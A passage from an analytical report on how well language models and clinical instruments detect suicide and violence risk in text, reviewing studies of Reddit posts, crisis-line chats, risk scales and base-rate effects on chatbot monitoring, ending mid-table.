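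Haiku's errors were mostly small, and its ratings were within one level of the psychiatrist's on 89% of posts. Every method did poorly on Ideation, where the best F1 was 0.324. The researchers think that text alone is often not enough to tell a passive wish to be dead from general distress, which an interviewer would do by asking.

Having Haiku reason through the criteria step by step before answering cut its macro F1 on the Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435. On a second set of 405 single sentences, which a clinician had written for the purpose, it raised Haiku's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5%. The researchers suspect that reasoning helps with short, clean statements but leads the model away from the definitions on long, untidy ones, though two sets of text can't establish this. It is unclear which set a chat resembles more, because each message may be a single sentence while the whole conversation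 runs to thousands of words. Reasoning also took about five seconds per post instead of half a second, and cost three times as much.

Krishnan and colleagues credit the clinical prompt with most of the improvement over the moderation tool, but they acknowledge that their comparison can't fully show this because the prompt and the underlying system changed together. To separate the two effects, they would also need to give the same LLMs a prompt that names the scale but defines nothing. Macro F1 varied by only about 0.02 across three versions of the clinical prompt on Gemini, so the exact wording seems to matter little as long as the prompt includes the definitions.

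The same psychiatrist wrote the scale, the reference labels and the prompt, so a higher score means closer agreement with one person's reading. Two colleagues from his department re-rated 20 of the posts and never differed from him or from each other by more than one level, but he alone assigned the other 496 labels. The corpus contains no ordinary conversation or chatbot transcripts, and the researchers kept only posts with enough text to judge. People on such a forum write for strangers and have to explain themselves, whereas a chatbot user might type one bleak sentence between unrelated questions.

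### Grading crisis-line chats

Crisis line transcripts are closer to chatbot conversations, because the person in distress is writing back and forth with someone. Two studies used chats from krisenchat, a German text service for people up to age 25.

The first study, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025), trained a classifier on labels from the Columbia scale. Three trained raters sorted 1,348 chat encounters into three groups: not suicidal, suicidal ideation (a wish to be dead, or thoughts of suicide without a method), and a more advanced group with a method, intent, preparation or an attempt. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,011 encounters and tested it on the other 337. It recognised practically every non-suicidal chat and missed about 1% of the suicidal ones. It was less accurate at grading the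 suicidal chats, correctly labelling 65% of the ideation group and 72% of the advanced group. About three in ten of the chats it assigned to each of these two groups did not belong there.

The near-perfect separation partly reflects how the researchers built the dataset. They checked the non-suicidal chats by hand and replaced any that contained suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. They also dropped sessions too short to assess, which a monitor can't do. The classifier's probabilities for the two suicidal groups were also too high at the lower end and too low above 50%, so an alert threshold of, say, 60% wouldn't correspond to a 60% probability until someone recalibrated the model.

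These young people were also talking to counsellors. The researchers wrote an example chat in which the writer says "no", they don't have a specific plan, and explains what is stopping them, which reads like a reply to a counsellor's question. A classifier trained on such replies may do worse on a chatbot log where nobody has asked such questions.

A larger Israeli study gives some support to building clinical knowledge into the software. In *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) used 17,654 chats from an online crisis service. The service's volunteers had marked about 17% of the chats as showing active suicidal thoughts. The researchers compiled phrases that express risk factors from the main theories of suicide, such as hopelessness and the feeling of not belonging, and trained a model to track them.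 This raised the model's sensitivity from 73% to 78%, while PPV stayed near 69%.

The labels in that study show another difficulty with reading logs. The volunteers judged each chat while they were in it. Three clinical psychologists later classified 600 of the chats without seeing the volunteers' labels, and the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Grimland and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have had a better sense of the person because they were there at the time. A monitor, like the psychologists, always reads chats it took no part in.

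The second krisenchat study, *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), scored chat transcripts on all 16 yes-or-no items of the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk (NGASR). Five of the items, including hopelessness, suicide plans and previous attempts, count for three points each, and the total puts a person in one of four risk bands from low to very high. Four counsellors with psychology training rated 100 transcripts, 25 from each band, and the LLM Mixtral-8x7B rated the same transcripts.

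The model scored concrete items well. For hearing voices, its sensitivity and specificity averaged 0.97. For social withdrawal, the average was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the counsellors had agreed closely with one another on that item. Both the counsellors and the model found hopelessness difficult to score, and the model agreed with the counsellors much less than they agreed among themselves. The model did worst on suicide plans, finding 4% of them when its prompt contained no worked examples.

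Adding up the items made these misses more serious, because a missed item can only lower the total. The most heavily weighted items are worth three points each and the moderate band runs from 5 to 8, so overlooking one suicide attempt can move some people down a band. Without examples, the model put 93% of the low-risk cases in the low band, along with about half of everyone else. It recognised only 6% of the very-high-risk cases. Examples raised this to 31%, which is still poor for the group that matters most.

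The model's explanations were sometimes incoherent. In one, the model wrote that the patient had confirmed a plan for suicide, but its conclusion was that the patient had expressed no current suicidal thoughts. Anyone using such explanations to justify an alert, or the lack of one, would need to check them.

Transcript length may also have affected the ratings. People in the very high band sent a median of 370 messages, compared with 74 in the low band. They may have written more because they were in more trouble, but a rater also has more chances to find each item in a longer transcript. A monitor that adds up items over a conversation could therefore move users to a higher band because they write more, and keep users who write little in the lowest band.

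Mixtral-8x7B is an old model, and it worked from retrieved excerpts instead of whole transcripts. Current models would probably do better, but we can't assume they have solved the problem, since the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 did worse than Haiku in the Reddit benchmark. Disagreement among the people who supply the labels also limits how well a model can do. The four counsellors agreed well on who was at low risk (0.91 on a scale like kappa) but only weakly on who was at high risk (0.63).

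For suicide, the first premise holds only weakly. Software can usually tell whether a text is about the writer's own suicidal thoughts, and it can roughly rank texts by severity. But it often gets the exact level wrong, so responses tied strictly to levels would often be wrong too.

### Scoring violence risk

There is far less evidence for violence. In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o score one case on the TRAP-18, the instrument for planned attacks by people who mostly act alone. ChatGPT received a guide to the 18 indicators and an anonymised case file of 2,850 words, and two experienced assessors coded the same file. The assessors took two and a half to three hours each, and ChatGPT took less than two minutes.

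The two assessors and ChatGPT agreed on all eight warning behaviours, rating fixation, leakage and a directly communicated threat as present and the other five as absent. They agreed less on the ten background characteristics. Kappa was 0.58 between the two assessors, and ChatGPT's kappa was 0.62 with one of them and 0.23 with the other.

The researchers then ran the same file through ChatGPT five more times, on settings meant to give the same output each time. The results for fixation, identification and last resort each changed in one run. These changes made no practical difference here, because ChatGPT found leakage and a direct threat in every run, and a single warning behaviour is enough to call for active management. If fixation had been the only sign, the same text could have led to active management on one run and only monitoring on the next.

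ChatGPT could code an indicator as present, absent or unknown, but was instructed to choose absent if the evidence was unclear. That may be tolerable for a case file that a professional has already assembled. But most TRAP-18 indicators leave no evidence in a chat log, so the same instruction would make nearly everyone look low-risk.

Even a flawless result would have shown little about monitors. The file described someone who had already come to assessors' attention, and the trial included no files on people who were angry but harmless, so it provides no estimate of the false alarm rate. Both human coders co-wrote the paper, as did J. Reid Meloy, who owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from it. Acklin and colleagues call the work exploratory and want human assessors to stay in charge, which seems right.

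### Letting the chatbot ask

If missing answers are the main problem, an obvious remedy is to have the chatbot ask the questions. LLMs can do reasonably well with material from a proper interview. *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that researchers in Oxford and London tested 11 LLMs on transcripts of psychiatric interviews, in which a clinician had asked about the symptoms, and that some identified people at risk of psychosis with around 80% accuracy.

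General-purpose chatbots don't reliably ask whether a user is suicidal or unsafe. The VERA-MH benchmark, which grades chatbots rather than users, checks whether the chatbot clarifies a possible risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the clinician validation of the benchmark, an LLM judge reviewed 90 simulated conversations with two OpenAI models and one from Google. The judge gave half the conversations the worst rating on this check because the chatbot hadn't established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

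The judge seems good at this job. Six clinicians rated the same conversations, with three rating each one, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale similar to kappa. The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. LLMs may not score instruments from text equally well, because a transcript shows whether a chatbot asked a direct question but may not show how much danger the user is in.

The same validation study has some evidence on that harder task. The clinicians also rated the simulated users' suicide risk, and 72% of their ratings matched the level that the designers had set. Nearly all the other ratings were too low. The LLMs playing the users may not have conveyed the intended risk, but real people often don't convey theirs either.

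Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, built a system that does ask. It divides the work among three LLM agents:

1. A therapy chatbot called Amanda talks with the user.
2. A supervisor reads the conversation and looks for signs of suicide risk, partner violence or substance misuse.
3. When the supervisor finds one, an assessor works through a structured protocol and records the results in fixed data fields, while the chatbot tries to keep the tone of a therapy session.

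This design leaves a field empty when nobody has covered the item. In simulated conversations, the chatbot completed full risk assessments most of the time and maintained the quality of the therapy, so the approach looks feasible. It is less clear how well it would work with real users, who can change the subject, close the window or lie.

The supervisor still relies on volunteered remarks to determine when the questions should begin. Vowels and colleagues had reason to add the supervisor, because in an earlier study Amanda alone detected risk in only a minority of the cases where a human coder did. They also tested how well two LLMs could assess written accounts based on the experiences of 180 people. The models' severity ratings agreed substantially with the people's own, but the models had more difficulty with suicidality than with partner violence or substance misuse.

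The VERA-MH rubric penalizes a chatbot for unnecessary safety questions, though less severely than for failing to ask a needed one. Someone who wants help with a cover letter and mentions a bad week probably doesn't need six questions about suicide. A sensible design might start with one plain question and continue only if the answer gives a reason to, as the Columbia screener does.

Asking also helps much less with violence, because a person planning an attack has an obvious motive to lie.

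### Hard cases

The studies above removed some of the most awkward material before testing, but a monitor receives all of it. Krishnan and colleagues dropped 45 of the original 450 sentences in their second test set because the clinician had deliberately made them ambiguous. The NGASR study excluded people seeking help for someone else.

A novelist might ask a chatbot to improve a character's farewell letter. The words could match the top level of the Reddit scale, and the clinical prompt has no rule for invented narrators. Strictly, every item about the novelist is unknown, because the letter isn't evidence about them either way. A monitor could check the surrounding messages, since talk of chapters and plot makes it more likely that the letter is only fiction. It shouldn't ignore fiction, though, because a user may describe their own situation through a character. If the details start to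 resemble what the user has said about themselves, the chatbot could ask whether the story reflects their own life.

Dark humour is hard to score because a joke can mention a suicide method without any wish to use it. One of the clinician's test sentences names a way to die and then gives a comically trivial reason against it. The answer key puts it at the Behavior level, since the scale counts contemplating a method whether or not the person states any intent. A Columbia interviewer would be unlikely to score it that way, because they ask about methods only after the person has said yes to thoughts of killing themselves. Someone who was only joking would say no and not be asked about methods. A monitor that scores each item separately lacks this safeguard, although its designers could add it by having the chatbot ask the earlier question first. Treating every joke as harmless would also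 be risky, since people also joke about things they mean.

Worry about a friend is easier to score but harder to act on. The clinical prompt assigns a question about helping a suicidal friend to the lowest level, which is correct as a rating of the user. Haiku performed well at that level, with an F1 of 0.786, compared with 0.40 to 0.42 for the moderation tool. A company relying on the moderation tool alone would risk treating many worried friends as people in danger themselves. But the suicidal friend may be in serious danger, and an instrument that rates the user doesn't record that. The chatbot therefore needs to help the user support the friend, even when the user's own score is low.

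Some people have lived with suicidal thoughts for years and mention them as background, so a scale has to account for time. The Columbia screener uses fixed periods, which separate Mark's suicide attempt nine years ago from a recent one. The Reddit scale would put a post in which he described that attempt at the top level, along with a post from someone saying goodbye tonight. Past attempts still matter. In the Israeli crisis chats, they were mentioned more often when the volunteers had marked the person as suicidal. But a monitor needs to record the date separately from the event and mark it as unknown if the user hasn't given one, in which case the chatbot can ask.

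Finally, a user may deny being suicidal. A denial is more informative than silence, but how much more depends on how it came about. If the chatbot asks a leading question such as "you're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?", it invites a no, and the VERA-MH rubric counts such questions as potentially harmful. A user who knows that a yes will pause the chat or alert a therapist also has a reason to type no. A Columbia interviewer still asks about past attempts after a denial. A monitor could likewise count a denial as one piece of evidence without discarding what the user wrote earlier. If someone describes a plan and then says they are fine, a score that averages the two statements would hide the conflict from whoever reviews the alert.

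## How well the instruments predict harm in clinics

Even when scored perfectly, an instrument predicts harm poorly unless high scorers come to harm, or cause it, much more often than low scorers. Clinics are a good place to test this because trained staff question patients and can read their files, and researchers can later check death registers and criminal records.

Many studies summarise accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who later died by suicide had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing instruments, but we can learn little from it about how many alerts will be right.

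### Suicide scales over months and years

*Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that scored patients and then followed them to see who attempted or died by suicide. It found 35 such studies, excluded 14 as too prone to bias, and used the rest to judge 15 instruments. None of the 15 met the review's standard of sensitivity above 80% and specificity above 50%. This is a low bar, since a test with 50% specificity flags half of the people who will not attempt or die by suicide. The table gives six of the results.

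| Instrument | Patients | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD PERSONS scale | 2,972 in psychiatric emergency care | Attempt | 15% | 97% |
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | 29,772 seen after self-harm | Attempt | 97% | 20% |
| Beck Hopelessness Scale | 5,932 with depression or anxiety | Suicide | 89% | 42% |
| Scale for Suicide Ideation, current | 3,701 with depression or anxiety | Suicide | 53% | 83% |
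| Scale for Suicide Ideation, worst point | The same 3,701 | Suicide | 80% | 78% |
| Suicide question from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire | 84,418 in primary care | Suicide | 80% | 70% |

SAD PERSONS missed 85% of the people who went on to attempt suicide. The Manchester rule missed almost none of them, but it also flagged 80% of those who made no attempt.

The instruments in the last two rows come close to passing. Runeson and colleagues judged that the true sensitivity was probably too low for both, and the estimates are based on only 30 and 46 deaths. Even if they had passed, neither would have been practical for singling out patients. At these rates, the PHQ-9 question would flag about 25,000 of the 84,418 patients to include 37 of the 46 who died.

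The same outpatients completed two versions of the Scale for Suicide Ideation, one about the present and one about their worst point. The worst-point version identified far more of those who later died, which is consistent with the Columbia Lighthouse Project's reason for asking about the worst point. A monitor that sees only the current conversation is limited to the weaker, present-focused measure unless the user brings up the past.

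*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern across 53 samples in which researchers had divided patients into a high-risk and a lower-risk group. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The high-risk label was therefore informative, but nearly 95% of the patients who received it did not die by suicide. Its specificity was 79% and its sensitivity was 56%, which means that about 44 of every 100 suicides occurred in the lower-risk group.

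If anything, these figures overstate how well the instruments predict suicide. When a study reported several cut-offs, Large and colleagues used the one that gave the highest suicide rate in the high-risk group. They found signs that studies with stronger results were more likely to be published. They had expected newer studies to show better prediction than older ones but found no evidence of this. A category built from many risk factors was not much more strongly associated with suicide than some single factors.

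Routine assessments may miss even more people. *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, the training firm NB Medical's summary of guidance for doctors, reports that 80% of mental health patients who died by suicide had been judged to be at low risk when last seen. The figure is presumably higher than 44% because staff in ordinary practice call most of their patients low risk.

### Suicidal thoughts as a test

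Many scales include a patient's history, but a monitor's main evidence is what the person says about suicide. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, tested how well this sign alone predicts suicide. They combined 71 studies of nearly 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide, and compared those who had expressed suicidal thoughts with those who hadn't.

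Expressing suicidal thoughts had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%, with an AUC of about 0.68. Sensitivity was 46% among psychiatric patients and 22% among other people, although the researchers had expected it to work better outside psychiatry, where people tend to have fewer other risk factors. The positive predictive value was 3.9% for psychiatric patients and 0.3% for everyone else.

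The studies used to calculate the PPV followed people for nine years on average, and someone with no suicidal thoughts in the first year may have them in the eighth. The low sensitivity therefore shows that one answer goes out of date. We can't infer from it what people would have said in their last week, or that most people who die by suicide never tell anyone beforehand.

The same meta-analysis gives some support to grading severity as the Columbia scale does, with a suicide plan ranked above a wish to die. People who had described a plan had about 8.5 times the odds of suicide compared with people who hadn't. People who had expressed a wish to die had about 3 times the odds compared with people who hadn't. Only four studies covered plans and two covered a wish to die, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

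The Columbia scale predicts harm only modestly well. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* (Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Randall and colleagues in which the scale's AUC was 0.67 for later suicide attempts and 0.68 for deaths. It also cites a comparison of four widely used instruments, including the Columbia scale, in which none had an AUC above 0.67 for attempts.

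Clinicians using their own judgement have done about as badly. In the study by Randall and colleagues, clinicians' AUC was 0.73 for suicide attempts but 0.55 for deaths, hardly better than chance. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarises research in which most scales, used after an episode of self-harm, predicted no better than the clinician's rating or the patient's own, and some did considerably worse.

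### The next week or month

A five-year forecast is of little use to someone deciding what to do tonight. The most relevant evidence on shorter periods comes from Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department, where nurses and other staff used the short Columbia screener at routine intake. In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) linked the records of 18,684 patients to Sweden's register of deaths. The best cut-off was grade 3, thoughts about how one might kill oneself, which had a specificity of 76%. The PPVs in the table are calculated from the study's other figures.

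| Time after screening | Suicides | AUC | Sensitivity at grade 3 or above | PPV at grade 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 13 | 0.72 | 57% | 0.16% |
| One month | 30 | 0.69 | 54% | 0.35% |
| One year | 107 | 0.62 | 41% | 1.0% |

The screener ranked patients by risk most accurately over the first week, which fits an instrument that measures a present state. But its PPV was lowest over that week, because few patients die by suicide in any one week. Mark, the invented patient with a grade of 3, would have met the cut-off. Of the patients at his grade or above, roughly one in 600 died by suicide within a week and one in 100 within a year.

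Better questions or better training would not solve this problem. Bjureberg and colleagues calculate that a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, far more accurate than any available, would still have had a PPV of only 1.3% for the first week. They consider the risk among high scorers too low to justify admitting all of them to hospital, but think the screener could help staff start a conversation about suicide or decide whom to assess more fully.

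Thirteen deaths are too few for a precise estimate, and the AUC for the first week could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.86. About a fifth of the patients had incomplete ratings, which the researchers filled in statistically. These patients were more likely to be men and to have psychosis or a substance use disorder. If the people who are hardest to interview are also at unusual risk, the results could be biased in either direction.

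The question about behaviour was informative over the short term. Patients who had attempted suicide or prepared for an attempt in the past three months had about six times the odds of dying within a week. After a year the odds ratio had fallen to 2.6, so the date of an attempt matters a good deal.

### Machine-learning predictors

Hospital records contain far more information than any questionnaire, including diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier visits and doctors' notes. Researchers have trained machine-learning models on these records, hoping to find combinations of details that people miss. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of such models, covering 35 million records, in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*.

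In the cohort studies, the models had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide, with an AUC of 0.69. At a base rate of 0.7%, the PPV was 6%. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, sensitivity and specificity were almost the same, but the PPV was 17% because the outcome is more common.

Some studies reported much better results because of how researchers chose the patients. Case-control studies compare people who harmed themselves with people who did not, often in equal numbers. Sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in these studies and 46% in the others. A half-and-half sample also inflates the PPV, as did the high share of risky conversations in Areias and colleagues' synthetic test set.

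Spittal and colleagues separate the quality of a model from the rarity of the outcome with a quantity called the positive likelihood ratio (LR+):

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

odds after a flag = odds before a flag × LR+

The pooled LR+ for suicide was about 10, so a flag raised a person's estimated odds of suicide about tenfold. How high the risk was after a flag depends on the odds before it. The table shows the PPV that the same model would have in different groups over one year.

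| Outcome and group | Base rate | PPV with an LR+ of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% |

A shorter time window also lowers the PPV. Within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. A better model with an LR+ of 20 would have a PPV of 58% over the year but 30% over the first four weeks, when a warning would be most useful to staff.

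Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than traditional scales, which may be slightly harsh. The risk categories that Large and colleagues studied had an LR+ of about 2.7 and reached a PPV similar to the models' only over five years. But much of the difference could come from the models' stricter thresholds. Where studies reported several thresholds, the review used the one that flagged roughly the top 5% of patients, and a traditional scale would also look more specific if it flagged so few. The evidence is also weak, because the reviewers rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias.

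The Durham Risk Score, a 23-item checklist, seems to predict suicide attempts better than pessimists about these instruments would expect. Kimbrel and colleagues built it from three American studies with 35,654 participants. In the half of the sample they kept back for testing, its AUC was 0.92. Across the whole sample, 82% of the people who attempted suicide over the next one to three years had scores in the top 15%.

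The Durham score warrants caution because its test was relatively easy. The researchers split a national survey at random, so about 96% of the test group came from the same survey as most of the development group. Testing the score in a new hospital or country would be harder. A general population also includes many people with no sign of trouble, whom a checklist can easily rank below someone with a long psychiatric history.

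Even if the Durham score holds up, a high AUC doesn't eliminate false alarms. In the sample, 288 people attempted suicide, less than 1% of the total. By the study's figures, only about 4% of people with the top 15% of scores made an attempt. About 22% of those in the top 1% did, a high rate for this field, but that group included only 27% of all the people who made attempts.

### Violence

Violence instruments have much higher PPVs. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples with 24,847 people from prisons, secure hospitals and general psychiatric hospitals. Violence instruments such as the HCR-20 and the VRAG had a median PPV of 41%. When both moderate and high ratings counted as a flag, their sensitivity was 92% and their specificity was 36%. Their median AUC was 0.72, the same as the Columbia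 screener's over one week.

The PPV is higher mainly because violence was common among these people. In the typical sample, 32% were violent during follow-up, so a flag raised a person's estimated probability of violence only from about 32% to about 41%. At a base rate of 32%, the risk categories in the review by Large and colleagues would have had a PPV of about 56% if their sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. The comparison doesn't suggest that violence is easier to predict than suicide.

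Fazel and colleagues also included a broader range of outcomes than suicide studies that count only deaths. They accepted violence recorded in clinical files, including incidents inside institutions, even when no conviction followed, so a minor incident such as a fight on a ward could count alongside a serious assault.

A low rating was more informative than a flag. Of the people rated low risk, 91% were not violent, compared with 68% of everyone in a typical sample. Fazel and colleagues calculated that a median of ten low-risk people could leave an institution before one violent act occurred. They suggest using the instruments to screen out people at low risk. That may make sense in a prison, but it helps little with suicide. In the groups that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, about 99.3% of all patients would not die by suicide within the year, compared with about 99.6% of unflagged patients.

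A later review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), covers 50 studies of 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals, 88% of them men. The pooled AUC for new violent offences was 0.69 for both the VRAG and Version 2 of the HCR-20. Version 3 had too few suitable studies to pool. Only nine studies reported measures such as PPV, which ranged from 30% to 74% for violence. The reviewers rated 49 studies at high risk of bias. Only one study had checked calibration, meaning whether the predicted probabilities matched what happened.

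The ten historical factors of the HCR-20 had an AUC of 0.72 on their own, and the full set of 20 factors did no better, at 0.69. Ogonah and colleagues suggest that using only the historical factors could save staff time. This finding is inconvenient for monitoring conversations, because the historical factors are the ones a chat log is least likely to contain, and monitoring cannot change them. The clinical factors, which include violent thoughts and instability, may still matter for planning care, but they did not noticeably improve these predictions.

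The PPV of 41% does not carry over to mass attacks. Suppose one person in a million commits such an attack in a given year. A typical violence instrument, with an LR+ of about 1.4, would raise the probability for a flagged person to 1.4 in a million. A test with an LR+ of 100, ten times the LR+ of the pooled suicide models, would raise it to about one in 10,000, which still means about 10,000 false alarms for each attacker found.

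Such a test would also be hard to check. If there is one attack per million people a year, the expected number of attacks over four years in a group as large as the one Fazel and colleagues included is 0.1. The existing instruments also draw on evidence about ordinary violence, often by people with a record of it, and a planned attack by someone with no record may have quite different precursors.

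### The case against risk categories

Critics of risk scores point out that most people labelled high-risk won't die by suicide, and that a large share of the people who do die by suicide, sometimes more than half, were labelled low-risk. A hospital that reserves its best care for high scorers will give much of it to people who don't need it for suicide prevention and withhold it from many who do. Spittal and colleagues therefore want every patient treated for self-harm to receive a needs assessment, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and aftercare that has worked in trials.

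They also compared the machine-learning models with 12 principles for a good screening programme. The models clearly met one principle, that researchers understand how common the condition is and whom it affects. The models partly met a second, that there is an agreed response to a positive result. They failed the other ten, which include adequate accuracy and evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms.

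The English rule against acting on risk scores comes from NICE's guideline *Self-harm* (NG225, 2022). Under the same guideline, staff should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict harm or to decide on treatment and discharge. A monitor with three alert levels would conflict with this guideline if the levels were presented as predictions of harm or determined who got help.

NG225 still includes risk formulation, which has caused confusion. Lundahl (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, notes that a formulation draws on much the same factors as the old scales, and suspects that this is one reason risk assessment remains widespread in Britain. Guidelines in Australia and New Zealand now also advise against using assessments for prediction. Assessments remain compulsory in many other countries, including the United States, and clinicians who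 skip them may face lawsuits or criticism from regulators.

Lundahl doubts that real-time monitoring could make suicide prediction work, because suicide is even rarer over short periods and often follows from several things that change quickly. The Stockholm results support the first reason but are less clear on the second, since the screener ranked patients better over a week than over a year. Measuring more often might improve the ranking further, but the much lower base rate over short periods would still make prediction difficult.

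In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that NICE went too far, because its committee drew firm conclusions from a review that included very little evidence. This is a fair criticism of the process. But the reviews by Large, McHugh and Spittal and their colleagues cover far more studies, and none found a scale or model that could pick out the patients who would die without also raising many false alarms. A better evidence review would probably have led the committee to word its conclusions more cautiously, but not to approve the scales.

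### When treatment prevents the predicted harm

Defenders of the instruments reply that successful treatment can make a correct rating look wrong. Suppose a nurse rates a man as high risk, the team treats him, and he recovers. The study will record a false alarm, although the rating may have been correct and the treatment may have prevented harm. Ogonah and colleagues acknowledge that when staff use an instrument continuously to manage risk, researchers can't easily tell a wrong prediction from a successful intervention.

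In the review by Large and colleagues, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide. If treatment prevented half of the suicides that would otherwise have occurred in that group, the rate without treatment would have been 11%. For that rate to reach 50%, treatment would have had to prevent about nine in ten. Lundahl reports that hospital admission, one of the most common responses to a high rating, has not been shown to reduce suicide at all. Accounting for suicides prevented by treatment therefore can't turn a very low PPV into a high one.

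The argument that treatment prevented some of the predicted harm has more force against the claim that the scales miss nearly half of all suicides. For every 56 suicides in the high-risk group, there were 44 in the lower-risk group. If treatment halved suicides in the high-risk group, there would have been 112 without it, and sensitivity would have been about 72% instead of 56%. The argument also matters more for violence, because the PPVs are already substantial. If supervision and treatment prevented a third of the violence among flagged people, a PPV of 41% would have been just over 60% without them.

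There is little direct evidence that the effect is this large. Fazel and colleagues compared studies in which assessors scored people at the time with studies in which researchers scored old files. Only in the first kind could staff have acted on the scores, so a large effect would have made the instruments look less accurate there. They predicted about equally well in both. This is only a partial test, because the patients in the old files had also received care from clinicians with their own views about who was dangerous.

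In Stockholm, the hospital immediately admitted 1,928 of the 3,776 patients who scored 3 or more. Within a week, three of those admitted and four of the others had died by suicide. Within a year, 24 of those admitted and 13 of the others had. Doctors presumably admitted the patients who worried them most, so follow-up data alone can't show whether admission helped or harmed. Fazel and colleagues call for trials that directly test how intervention affects the results.

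### Using the instruments to organise care

The other main reply is that the instruments were never meant only to predict. An HCR-20 assessment is meant to end in a plan, and most accuracy studies leave out that part. Fazel and colleagues accept that their review looked only at prediction, and say that an instrument may also remind clinicians to ask about things they can change. They prefer structured instruments to unstructured judgement because the instruments are more transparent and reliable, provided that nobody uses a score alone to decide on detention or release.

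This defence justifies the questions, and perhaps the formulation, but not the cut-offs. A Columbia interview can reveal that someone has a plan, and a clinician can respond to that today whether or not the grade predicts what will happen next month. A clinician can also respond to what they learn about Mark's brother and the unanswered phone calls. A hospital that used the grade to decide who gets a bed would still need evidence that it sorts patients by risk well enough.

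The claim that instruments improve care also needs its own evidence, and there is little. Fazel and colleagues say trials should test whether structured assessment reduces violence and other bad outcomes. Lundahl argues that staff can discuss crises and make safety plans with every distressed patient without assessing risk. If that works as well, the instruments add little besides paperwork. A fair trial would compare patient outcomes under the two approaches.

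## Predictive value among chatbot users

Most patients in the clinical studies had sought medical care for a problem or were in an institution because they had been violent. Most chatbot users want help with something ordinary, such as an email or a recipe. True cases are therefore much rarer among them, which lowers the positive predictive value (PPV) of any monitor.

### How common suicidal conversations are

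In the most widely used estimate, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI put the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number of such users at 1.2 million a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The share of messages is probably lower than the share of users because even someone in crisis writes about other things.

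No company seems to have published a newer estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a higher number of weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new percentage. If the share had stayed the same, the total would be about 1.35 million people. Krishnan and colleagues still used the older figure of 1.2 million in 2026. Anthropic's description of its classifier doesn't include its alert rate. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which may contain newer data.

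The 0.15% figure is uncertain, and OpenAI warns that it may change substantially because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of rare events. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure, even if nobody was suicidal. OpenAI doesn't give the error rates behind its estimate, so the true share of such conversations could be well below 0.15%. But the estimate also leaves out anyone who is suicidal and doesn't write about it.

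### A week with ten million users

Suppose a company monitors 10 million users for a week with a tool that has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. That sensitivity is generous, since the machine-learning models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed had the same specificity but identified only 45% of suicides.

Suppose first that a true case is a person who dies by suicide within the week. At an illustrative rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 1,000 of these users would die by suicide each year, or about 19 a week. The monitor would flag 15 of those 19. It would also flag 5% of everyone else, or about 500,000 people, so only one alert in 32,500 would be correct.

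Now suppose that a true case is a person who currently has suicidal intent, and that the base rate is OpenAI's 0.15%. The monitor would flag 12,000 of the 15,000 true cases, and the number of false alarms would barely change. The table shows the results for both targets, and how they would change if specificity rose to 99.9%.

| What counts as a true case | True cases | Specificity | True alerts | False alarms | PPV |
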